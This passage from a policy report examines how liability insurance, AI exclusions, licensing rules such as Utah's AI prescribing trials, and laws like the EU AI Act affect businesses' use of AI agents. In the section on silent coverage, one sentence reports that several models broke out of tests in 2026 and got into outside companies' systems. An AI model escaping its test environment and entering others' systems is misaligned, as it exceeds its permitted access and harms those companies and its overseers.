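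This obstacle is not entirely new, because cyber insurers already face some risk that one fault will affect many companies at once. CSIS argues that a fault in a model could automatically spread to every company using it, whereas a security breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to every company with the same software. But it also compares such a fault to the CrowdStrike outage, in which one faulty software update did spread that way.

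The cost for a large insurer would also be lower than the table shows. Such an insurer also covers fires and storms, which rarely happen in the same year as a model failure, so the same capital can support several kinds of policy. A fault in a model may also do little harm at most of the firms that use it. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could absorb an AI catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with some strain.

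Insurers can also refuse to cover the risk that their customers share. Trout and colleagues advise them, for now, to exclude losses that begin with a failure at the model's supplier. A shop's policy might then pay when the shop's own instructions cause its agent to make an error, but not when a faulty update causes errors in every agent running on that model. The insurer would need detailed logs to determine the cause. Such a policy would be affordable, but it would leave the shop uninsured against the supplier's failures, which the shop can do least to prevent.

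### What the new exclusions remove

Many American insurers build their policies from standard wording by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced three generative AI exclusions that insurers can choose to add to commercial general liability policies. These policies pay when a business injures someone, damages their property or causes certain other harms, such as defamation.

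Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of the forms. CG 40 47, the broadest, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that covers products a business has sold and work it has completed.

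All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that CG 40 47 defines generative AI as a trained model or system able to create content or responses, including text and code. Agents built on language models seem to fit this definition. A slight link to AI can also be enough. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) quotes a researcher's warning that if a contractor uses AI for a single estimate and that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply even though people did the rest of the job.

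Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W.R. Berkley's excludes any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A business could lose its cover because the person suing it mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. CSIS reasonably calls this excessive.

In July 2026 Verisk confirmed that it was drafting exclusions specifically for agents. These may matter most where an agent causes harm through an action, such as opening a valve, and insurers and customers could dispute whether the harm arose from generated content.

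The three standard forms affect fewer agents than their breadth suggests. General liability policies do not usually pay for purely financial losses, so the wholesaler's wine order was probably never covered. Professional liability policies do pay for a client's financial losses from bad work, so exclusions in those policies could matter much more to a law firm or an accountant that uses agents.

### How many policies contain them?

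There is good evidence that AI exclusions are being written and filed with states, but almost none that they are being added to customers' policies. News reports often treat these steps, along with state approval, as the same event.

| Step | Who acts | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The form exists | ISO or an insurer writes the wording | Three standard forms in January, with agent exclusions in draft by July |
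| Filed | An insurer submits the form to state regulators | More than 60 insurers, and 4,078 state-level records by 31 July |
| Approved or in force | The insurer gains the right to use it | Regulators approved over 80% of large insurers' requests by April, and 2,369 records were in force by 31 July |
| Attached | The insurer adds it to a customer's policy | No public count |

CSIS takes the 80% figure from a report in The Information, and it covers requests by subsidiaries of large insurers. Rosanes takes the record counts from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors. An insurer that files one form across the country can account for dozens of records, so 4,078 records do not mean thousands of insurers.

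*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) supports its headline only with the number of filing records in force. That number does not show how many policies carry the exclusion, because an insurer with one approved form may have added it to a million policies or to none. AIG, for example, filed an exclusion but says it has no current plans to use it.

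Reports from late 2026 describe AI exclusions spreading through commercial insurance but don't measure how common they are. In October, brokers were urging clients to check their policies, according to *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026). In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) said exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Erin Kenneally's view that most companies have not bought AI insurance and many have lost their existing AI cover. Kenneally has an interest in the problem because her new company sells insurers the evidence to price AI risk.

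In September, though, most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). Large brokers are also resisting broad exclusions. Marsh's chief executive warned that one could cause "real confusion and uncertainty", according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026). It seems that insurers have obtained the right to exclude AI across most of the country, but that nobody has shown how often they use it. Many business policies renew on 1 January, so the 2027 renewals should make this much clearer.

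Counting exclusions could also understate how much cover has been lost. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may narrow a definition or revise a policy's basic text instead of adding a visible exclusion. Insurers in the "surplus lines" market, which covers unusual risks, generally don't have to file their wording with states, so their exclusions would not appear in the records. Other insurers cover AI losses but cap the payout at a small fraction of the policy's normal limit.

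CSIS also cites a grid that makes the gap look larger than it is. The grid, adapted from work by the broker Aon, compares 14 AI risks with eight types of policy. Cover is available in 13 of the 112 boxes, limited in nine and excluded in the other 90. But a firm needs only one policy to cover each risk, so it could be fully covered even if most of the boxes were marked "excluded". An employment policy, for example, isn't expected to pay for a product recall, whether or not AI is involved. The grid also dates from 2023, before the new exclusions existed.

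### Policies that do not mention AI

For now, most cover for agents is "silent coverage", meaning that it comes from policies that neither include nor exclude AI. These are mainly cyber, general liability, technology and directors' policies, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. A firm with such a policy may well be covered, since insurers usually have to pay for a loss that fits the policy unless an exclusion applies.

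Insurance is less reliable when an AI agent causes an unfamiliar kind of loss. In 2026, several models broke out of tests and got into outside companies' systems. Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* then pointed out that most cyber policies assume a human attacker, so they may not cover losses caused by an agent acting alone.

Insurers may also be underestimating the AI risk they already cover. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey of businesses, only one in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys differed in both respondents and questions, so the gap is only suggestive. Large unexpected claims would give insurers a strong reason to start using the exclusions they have filed.

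### What insurers offer instead

A few insurers sell affirmative coverage, meaning policies that explicitly cover AI losses. These policies differ most in what triggers a payout.

Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, pays when an AI system performs worse than agreed. The insurer's experts examine the system, and both sides agree on an accuracy or error rate. The customer can claim if the system does worse, and nobody has to sue when the losses are the customer's own. One customer uses aiSure for an AI tool that screens mortgages.

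Armilla sells policies backed by Lloyd's insurers, with limits up to $25 million. The policies cover legal costs and damages when an AI system underperforms, invents facts or breaks regulations. Testudo began selling cover in January 2026 to medium and large firms that use generative AI. Its policies cover lawsuits, but only if the claim is made while the policy is in force.

AIUC, the start-up whose sales argument appears in an earlier section, launched publicly in July 2025 (Fortune, 2025). It offers up to $50 million in coverage per customer if the customer's agent meets the company's own AIUC-1 standard. Outside testers check the agent every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026.

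In June 2026, CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its existing policy types, so customers don't have to buy a separate product or work out which of two policies applies.

None of these clearly solves the wholesaler's problem. Suppose its agent placed 10,000 orders last year and a performance policy allows ten serious errors. A mistaken order for 50,000 cases counts as one error, so the agent is well within the agreed rate and the policy pays nothing, even though the error cost $495,000. A policy that covers lawsuits does not help much either, because the wholesaler has lost its own money and no customer is suing it.

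The vendor's insurance would not fill the gap, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes, and the vendor's contract limits that to $24,000. A $50 million policy could reassure a buyer that the vendor will survive a lawsuit, but it does not raise that limit. A buyer who wants more has to negotiate a higher cap as well as ask for proof of insurance.

The labels on AI insurance products reveal little about the details of their coverage. Leung and colleagues counted a risk as covered if an insurer's public materials named it or used wording broad enough to include it, and they warn that the contracts may cover less. They also found that insurers emphasise different risks, such as falling accuracy at Munich Re and invented facts at Armilla.

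Firms that use someone else's model have fewer insurance options than firms that build their own. Since October 2024, AXA XL has offered an addition to its cyber policies that covers poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act. It applies mainly to companies that develop and run their own generative models, and may not help a business that uses ChatGPT. A developer can show an insurer how it built its model, but most firms that use another company's model know little about it.

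CSIS regards policy limits of $25 million to $50 million as a sign of how small this market is. Those limits are low for a bank or a hospital chain, but a wholesaler that could lose $495,000 does not need $50 million of cover. For most small firms, it matters more whether the policy covers the mistakes their agent is likely to make, and how much it costs.

The market will probably grow. The Geneva Association cites a Deloitte forecast that AI insurance could be worth $4.7 billion worldwide by 2032. Trout and colleagues are more hopeful. They think large companies could each buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030, provided insurers cooperate on data and standards.

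### Why developers insure themselves

AI developers have little insurance for their size. CSIS cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. Anthropic's copyright settlement was five times that amount, and Anthropic paid it from its own funds. Kalinich of Aon, which arranged OpenAI's cover, said insurers do not yet have enough capacity for frontier model providers.

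Shared models help to explain why. A developer's insurer must consider that one fault could lead thousands of customers to sue at once, whereas a wholesaler's insurer worries about one bad order. The developer's insurer also has few developers over which to spread that risk, and they all face similar lawsuits.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up a *captive*, an insurance company that a business owns and uses to insure itself. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some of their cyber and other online risks. The parent company pays premiums into the captive, which builds up a reserve and can buy reinsurance for the largest losses. A captive may bring tax advantages, but it does not pool the parent's risk with anyone else's, and the parent has to pay if the captive runs out of money.

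Limited insurance is unlikely to stop the largest developers from deploying agents. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was less than 2% of the $81 billion it raised in its November share offering. The settlement concerned the company's use of pirated books, rather than anything a model did for a customer, so it is a poor guide to the cost of agents' mistakes. A small developer has no such reserves, and a single large lawsuit could close it before its product reached many customers.

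### Which remedies would repair which tests?

CSIS matches its proposed remedies to the tests that AI fails or struggles with. Shared incident data would help insurers estimate average loss and loss frequency, because each has seen too few claims to do so alone. CSIS and Trout and colleagues both propose a voluntary, anonymous database at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They model it on an aviation scheme in which pilots report near misses in return for some protection from punishment. Reporting would be compulsory only for severe incidents.

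Pooled data has worked in medicine. Anaesthesia researchers studied insurers' malpractice claims to find which mistakes were killing patients and develop better practices. Trout and colleagues credit this research with helping to sharply reduce deaths, while premiums fell and insurance became easier to get.

However, AI agents change much faster than anaesthetics. Claims from 2026 may be a poor guide to the agents of 2028, which will do longer tasks and make different mistakes. A database also needs to record how much work agents do, since a hundred wrong refunds would be alarming out of 1,000 but impressive out of ten million. The data would still be worth collecting, because it would cost little and even figures that date quickly are better than none.

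Independent audits would close the information gap between insurers and the companies they insure, if insurers can trust the auditors. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 firms sell checks on AI in Britain alone, few if any of them accredited by the national body. An auditor paid by the company it inspects has some reason to be lenient. Insurers have good reason to find out which auditors are competent, because they lose money when they rely on a bad audit.

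Some American states want to license AI auditors. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that allows up to five verification bodies in a pilot starting in July 2027. Companies that choose to take part can use the result as evidence if someone sues them. An Ohio bill would go further and presume that the developer or deployer of a verified system is not liable for harms the audit covered, unless the victim can show serious misconduct. The bill would make AI easier to insure partly by addressing insurers' lack of information, but also partly by leaving more victims without compensation.

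A government backstop would cap insurers' maximum possible loss and might persuade them to offer higher limits. CSIS favours layered cover like that for nuclear accidents. It cites a sketch from Trout and colleagues in which private insurers cover about the first $500 million, an industry fund in the low tens of billions covers the next layer, and the government covers the rest. If the fund held $20 billion and a model failure cost $30 billion, private insurers would pay $0.5 billion, the fund $20 billion and taxpayers $9.5 billion.

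A free government backstop is valuable from the day it is given, although CSIS argues that it would cost nothing if no catastrophe happened. Companies that do not expect to pay for the worst failures also have less reason to prevent them. Charging developers for the backstop would reduce this problem, but nobody knows the right price.

The government would also have to define an AI catastrophe in advance. Nuclear reactors are at known sites, but a fault in an AI model could cause small losses at thousands of firms, some of which may have made their losses worse by running their agents carelessly. Vague terms can lead to long disputes. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to Merck's losses of roughly $1.4 billion, and they did not settle until January 2024.

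A simpler proposal is to make insurers state whether each type of policy covers AI, as Lloyd's required for cyber risks in phases from 2020. Some insurers would respond by excluding AI, so some firms would lose cover they might have had. Those firms would at least know this before an accident, and could buy another policy or limit what their agents do. Insurers could add up how much AI risk they hold, which they must do before they can judge their maximum loss, though this would not directly make AI risks meet any of Berliner's tests.

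China is using state direction instead. In March 2026 four government bodies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology, with AI among the priorities. The guidelines call for a national system of risk reserves and pilot schemes in three regions. The state-controlled insurer PICC was already testing a policy for companies whose generative AI infringes someone's copyright, portrait rights or reputation. The policy pays only after the person harmed makes a formal claim.

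CSIS contrasts this with the American exclusions and notes that Chinese technology insurance premiums grew by about 44% in 2025, compared with 7.4% for the whole industry. That growth came before the guidelines, and technology insurance covers much more than AI, so the figures are weak evidence of whether the policy works. State reserves could make premiums affordable, raise limits and help insurers survive a very large loss. Insurers would still need a way to learn which customers run their agents carefully. If PICC charges careful and careless firms the same price, the state may have to pay for the careless firms' losses.

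## Which AI agents need permission before they act?

A wholesaler without insurance can still let an agent order its wine if it accepts the risk, but a clinic needs permission before it lets an agent prescribe medicine, however much risk it is willing to accept. The effect of permits on the whole economy therefore depends on how much work requires permission.

### Three kinds of work

A firm can hand most tasks to an agent without approval. Anyone may write code, answer customers' emails or sell software. The law reserves other tasks, such as diagnosing an illness or representing a client in court, for licensed people. In a few fields, such as medical devices, driverless cars and drones, an authority has to approve the machine itself.

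Occupational licensing gives a rough idea of these groups' size in the United States. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*, 21.6% of employed people held a government licence to work in some occupation. The share was 6.4% in computer jobs, 8.9% in office jobs and 14.7% in sales, but 59.8% in legal jobs and 71.3% among health practitioners.

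The bureau does not count the jobs that only an approved machine could take over. Transport and material moving employs 7.3% of workers, or 6.1% excluding those already counted as licence holders. Even 6.1% overstates the share of such jobs, because it includes warehouse workers, and a warehouse robot needs no permit of this kind.

| Kind of work | Who must agree first | Rough share of US workers |
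|---|---|---|
| Coding, office work, most sales and manual work | Nobody | 72% |
| Medicine, law, parts of finance and other licensed work | A licensing body or the legislature | 22% |
| Driving, flying and similar work | An authority that approves the machine | At most 6% |

Licensed people also earn more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts median full-time pay at $1,450 a week for people with a licence and $1,131 for people with neither a licence nor a certificate. If average pay in each group matched the median, licence holders would receive about 26% of all wages.

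Much of the 72% is cooking, cleaning and building, which software cannot do. But licences are even less common in desk work, where about 12% of the 47 million people in computer, office, sales, business and finance jobs hold one.

Counting licences overstates the barrier in some occupations. Nearly half of education workers have a licence, and public schools usually require one of their teachers, but anyone can sell an AI maths tutor to parents. Doctors and lawyers also spend much of their time on paperwork that an agent could do without permission. In other occupations the count understates the barrier. Few legal assistants hold a licence, yet an agent that took over their work could easily start giving clients advice that only a lawyer may give. The count also leaves out licences held by firms, such as banking licences.

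The licensed share is unlikely to shrink soon, because states almost never stop licensing an occupation, though they now license fewer new ones. CLEAR's *US*, a summary of research by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that the share rose from about 5% in the 1950s to around 22% by 2016 and has stayed there since.

### Utah's trial in detail

Utah kept its licensing law and made an exception for one company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025, relaxes the licensing rules and some telehealth rules. The state's licensing division also promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, provided the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. Without that promise, doctors would have risked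 discipline for decisions they had not made.

The waiver lasts 12 months unless the state extends it, and either side can end it at any time for any reason. That makes it risky for a business to rely on, because a clinic that dismissed its renewal staff would have to rehire them if the state ended the waiver or chose not to extend it.

The first phase, full review, originally covered 250 patients in total, rather than 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines. In the second phase, doctors would check the next 1,000 patients' renewals after the pharmacy had received them, and in the third they would review 5–10% of renewals each month. Doctronic said in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn* (Nolan, 2026) that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare found that the system was still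 in the first phase.

Even so, the thresholds are low for catching rare mistakes. If an agent handles *n* cases without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 250 such cases, the rate could be as high as 1.2%. After 1,250, the limit falls to 0.24%, which is still 24 serious errors in every 10,000 renewals. Reviewers also learn from minor disagreements, so they know more than this calculation suggests, but a cautious official could reasonably ask for a longer trial.

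The early safety record is good but limited. About three months in, the Utah Office of AI Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Where doctors disagreed with the agent, Doctronic rated the risk to patients in its own analyses as "minor-to-moderate" at most. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. But doctors were approving every renewal, so the record is weak evidence of how the agent would perform alone. The office also had no robust evidence of benefits yet, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages.

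Doctronic told Nolan in January that it had a malpractice policy covering the AI, which would hold the AI to the same legal standards as a doctor. The AI was insured months before it had permission to work unsupervised, so a lack of insurance was not why doctors were still supervising it.

Utah's doctors had less power over the trial than the history of licensing might suggest. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had heard about the agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members called for the trial's immediate suspension. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) argued in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* that the trial was already safe because a doctor reviewed every renewal, and noted that the board's role is advisory.

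The objections concerned patients' safety as well as doctors' jobs. The board's chairman, Alan Smith, told Perrone that the approved list included blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Smith often finds that a patient's condition has changed after six months. Officials later removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discussed whether to require access to the patient's health record for renewals, since the record might show changes that the patient forgot to mention.

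Utah has moved faster with a later applicant. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that writes adults their first prescriptions for acne creams. Doctors check only the first 100 patients' prescriptions before the app issues them. For the next 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily. Utah may have moved faster because officials have become more confident, but acne creams are also much less dangerous than blood thinners, and the app can choose only from treatments that doctors approved beforehand.

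Utah cannot waive federal law, and the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's app might be a medical device that needs federal review. Doctronic would not tell Perrone whether it had sought federal permission. The FDA said it had authorised no AI chatbots, but it has signalled a hands-off approach under the current administration. A later administration could be stricter, and an agent permitted by several states might then have to stop operating in all of them.

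### When a licensed person signs off

Companies that cannot get a waiver usually have an agent prepare the work and a licensed person approve it. Doctronic's first phase works this way, as does a law firm where AI drafts a contract and a lawyer signs the final version. This is legal almost everywhere, so agents can work in licensed professions years before the rules change.

Human review also limits how much agents can save. If a doctor who costs $200 an hour takes five minutes to renew a prescription alone and two minutes to check an agent's work, the agent saves at most $10 per renewal.

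| Arrangement | Doctor's time per renewal | Renewals per hour of doctor's time | Cost of doctor's time per renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor works alone | 5 minutes | 12 | $16.67 |
| Doctor checks every renewal | 2 minutes | 30 | $6.67 |
| Doctor checks one in ten | 12 seconds on average | 300 | $0.67 |

Even if a doctor checks every renewal, the agent saves 60% of the doctor's time, enough to make it worth buying. But the clinic needs ten times as many doctors as it would if they checked one in ten, and a patient who asks at midnight may have to wait until morning. A better agent wouldn't improve either figure much, because the doctor's two minutes now account for most of the cost.

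The clinic could tell its doctors to check faster. A doctor who spent 20 seconds on each renewal could approve 180 an hour, but would probably miss many of the agent's mistakes. The doctor's signature would satisfy the law but do little to protect patients, and the doctor would still be answerable for whatever went wrong.

### A chatbot in traffic court

DoNotPay, an American company that sold what it called a "robot lawyer", planned to use its AI in court without a licensed lawyer. A defendant at a traffic hearing in February 2023 would wear an earpiece and repeat what the AI told them to say. The company's founder, Joshua Browder, cancelled the plan in January after several state bars objected. According to NPR's *A robot was scheduled to argue in court, then came the jail threats* (2023), one official mentioned a possible six months in jail. DoNotPay said it would concentrate instead on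 consumer disputes, such as cancelling subscriptions and reducing bills.

The rules against practising law without a licence stopped DoNotPay's service before any court had considered whether it worked. It may well not have worked. The Federal Trade Commission later alleged that the company had never tested whether its AI performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay paid $193,000 to settle. Today's models are far better at legal work, but the same rules apply to them.

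Lawmakers can stop requiring a licence for a task without abolishing the licence. In 1999 a federal court in Texas barred the sale of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people write wills and contracts, because it counted as practising law without a licence. Within months the Texas legislature exempted such software, as long as it carried a clear notice that it was no substitute for a lawyer. Licensing rules are therefore less rigid than the near-absence of repeals in the data suggests.

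In finance, American law lets a firm register as an investment adviser, so companies such as Betterment have managed customers' portfolios automatically since about 2010 without a person approving each trade. The firm answers to the regulator for what its software does. If states licensed medical or legal AI companies in the same way, they would still need permission, but no doctor or lawyer would have to sign each piece of work. Legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services, according to Perrone, many of them based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI.

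### Do general AI laws work as permits?

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring permission. It treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including choosing job applicants, deciding who gets a loan and marking exams. Before selling a system for one of these uses, the provider must assess the risks, document how it works, make it keep logs, and design it so that people can oversee it. The provider must then complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets these requirements.

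In most of these uses, the provider does the assessment itself. It has to register the system in an EU database but doesn't need official approval first. The main exceptions are some biometric systems, such as face recognition, and AI in products that already need an outside inspection, such as many medical devices. For a recruitment agent, the Act therefore adds cost and preparation time but no wait for government approval. The wholesaler's purchasing agent is not high-risk.

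The Act's human oversight rules require that someone be able to understand the system, overrule it and stop it, but not that a person approve each decision. An employer could let an agent reject applicants on its own and still comply with the Act, although EU data protection law separately restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for uses such as hiring and lending, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For now, these rules can keep a European firm from using agents only if it is holding back in anticipation of them.

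American state laws on advanced AI are less like permits. They apply to the large developers of the most capable models, not to the clinics and shops that use them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is less than Anthropic earned every ten minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

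Illinois goes further than the other two states. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Illinois law the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. But a developer can release a model before the audit. In all three states, an agent can start operating on the day its developer releases it.

For companies selling AI therapy, a narrower Illinois law on mental health care is much more restrictive than the state's law on frontier models. Since August 2025, the state has barred AI from providing therapy or making treatment decisions in mental health care, though licensed therapists may use it for administrative work.

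### What Congress could change

Some federal bills would open licensed work to agents. The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in the House in January 2025, would let an AI system count as a prescriber if a state allowed it and the FDA had authorised it. That would settle the legal question about Utah's trials, but companies would then need permission from both the state and the FDA. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced that September, would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total. It resembles a national version of Utah's programme, with the same drawback that each company must apply separately.

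The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026, which Politico published on 16 October, covers the most capable models. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Model evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

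Under Anthropic's bill, a company could go ahead if officials did nothing, which is close to the opposite of a permit. The bill would delay few agents, since a prescribing or purchasing agent is very unlikely to threaten imminent catastrophe.

The bill would also override some state laws, which could matter more for ordinary agents. Clinics and law firms would notice no difference if it displaced only rules about frontier developers. But if courts read it broadly enough to cover state licensing rules that keep AI out of medicine or law, it could remove the largest legal barrier to agents in those professions. Anthropic has said the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

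## Are these frictions slowing agents now?

Roughly 72% of American workers do jobs that require no permission to automate. It is hard to measure whether liability and insurance are slowing the use of agents in those jobs, because nobody can observe how many agents firms would use otherwise, and official statistics barely cover agents.

### What firms let agents do

Most official surveys ask only whether a firm uses AI of any kind. Census Bureau figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* show that the share of American firms that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated a recent average of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees. Later figures may be harder to compare, because an executive order has made the bureau ask about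 "Super Intelligence" instead of AI since 19 October. The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026) reports that AI use among British firms with at least ten employees rose from 12% to 35% in three years.

Much of this use is light. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux et al., 2026) found that 57% of American firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, and that 66% use it only to help people with tasks. About 117,000 businesses responded, roughly 10% of those asked. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI but that the executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. These findings fit the prediction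 of slow diffusion but don't show what causes it.

Official figures on agents are rare. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) found that 19.2% of businesses used AI and that 28.2% of those used "virtual agents or chat bots". That comes to about 5% of all Canadian businesses, and many of their chatbots probably only answer questions.

Private surveys find more use of agents, mostly at large companies. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), reports that 40% of respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller companies stayed at 22%.

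A firm can use many agents without letting any of them act alone. In a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, over half said their AI could act on its own, which could mean sorting email or paying suppliers (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). VentureBeat asked a more precise question of organisations that already deploy autonomous agents. In August 2026, 56% either let agents make some changes to live software without human review or were building systems to allow it within a year (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

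The figure had been 75% in July. Firms are unlikely to have changed their minds that quickly, so some of the fall may come from different respondents. Plumb links the result to weaknesses in the systems firms use to judge whether agents are reliable, rather than to liability or insurance.

Unsettled law on mistaken purchases evidently did not stop OpenAI from releasing agents that can spend consumers' money. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Dots can send email and make purchases through any accounts a user connects, and that the company opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Muse, a rival agent, in a month and a half. The number of accounts doesn't show how many people use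 Muse regularly, let alone how many purchases go unchecked.

### What firms say is stopping them

Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, runs the largest survey of why firms do not use AI, covering about 157,000 enterprises, mostly with ten or more employees. Firms that have considered AI but don't use it can choose from eight reasons. In 2025, 70% of them cited a lack of expertise, 54% unclear legal consequences and 53% worries about data protection and privacy. Only 18% said AI would not be useful. These figures are from *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council that advises the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (BCCI).

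Those percentages make unclear law look like a bigger obstacle than it is. Only 11.1% of firms had considered AI without using it, so about 6% of all firms cited unclear law. Another 20% used AI, and the remaining 69% had never considered it. Eurostat has no data on why they hadn't.

*Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) gives the 2025 results by firm size. The percentages below are shares of all firms in each size group, including those that use AI.

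| Reason for not using AI | 50–249 employees | 250 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| Data protection and privacy | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Lack of suitable data | 6.5% | 6.9% |
| Incompatible equipment or software | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Cost | 5.7% | 5.5% |
| Ethical concerns | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| Not useful | 2.1% | 1.6% |

Unclear law is the third most common reason for not using AI in both groups, ahead of cost. About 55% of large firms and 30% of medium-sized firms use AI. Among the rest, about 18% of large firms and 11% of medium-sized ones cite unclear law. The gap for lack of expertise is similar, at 23% and 15%, so large firms probably cite unclear law more often because more of them had considered AI, rather than because they especially fear lawsuits.

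The survey does not isolate concerns about liability, because "unclear legal consequences" could refer to responsibility for an agent's mistakes, copyright, employment law or the AI Act. The eight reasons firms could choose from do not include insurance. They also do not include AI making too many mistakes, so the survey cannot rank liability against accuracy.

The obstacles firms report are also a poor guide to what holds them back. Denmark had the EU's highest share of medium-sized firms citing a lack of expertise, at 15.4%, yet it also has the highest use of AI. Some firms probably discover what they lack only when they try to use AI.

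Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether these complaints are associated with lower AI use. They compared the share of firms using at least three kinds of AI across 24 industries in 15 EU countries. One measure combined worries about law, ethics and privacy, and a second covered practical problems, such as a lack of skills or data, incompatible systems, and no obvious use for AI.

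On average over 2021–2024, industries with legal, ethical and privacy worries one standard deviation higher had AI use 0.16 standard deviations lower, while practical problems had no clear link with use. In 2025, industries with practical problems one standard deviation higher had AI use 0.27 standard deviations lower, and the link with legal, ethical and privacy worries had disappeared. Cette and colleagues suggest that firms first hesitated because the technology was unfamiliar, and later found that they lacked what they needed to use it well.

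This is the best evidence that other obstacles now matter more than law, but it is not conclusive. The margin of error for 2025 allows a negative link almost two-thirds as strong as the earlier one. Firms that worry about the law also tend to report practical problems, which makes the two hard to separate. The share of firms reporting legal uncertainty rose over the period. A country's firms could also use three kinds of AI without letting an agent act unsupervised.

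Employment law, which is not specific to AI, mattered most in the analysis. Over the whole period, strict rules on hiring and firing were associated with lower use of AI in industries where workers change jobs often. A firm that cannot easily reorganise its staff has less to gain from an agent, even if it is fully insured.

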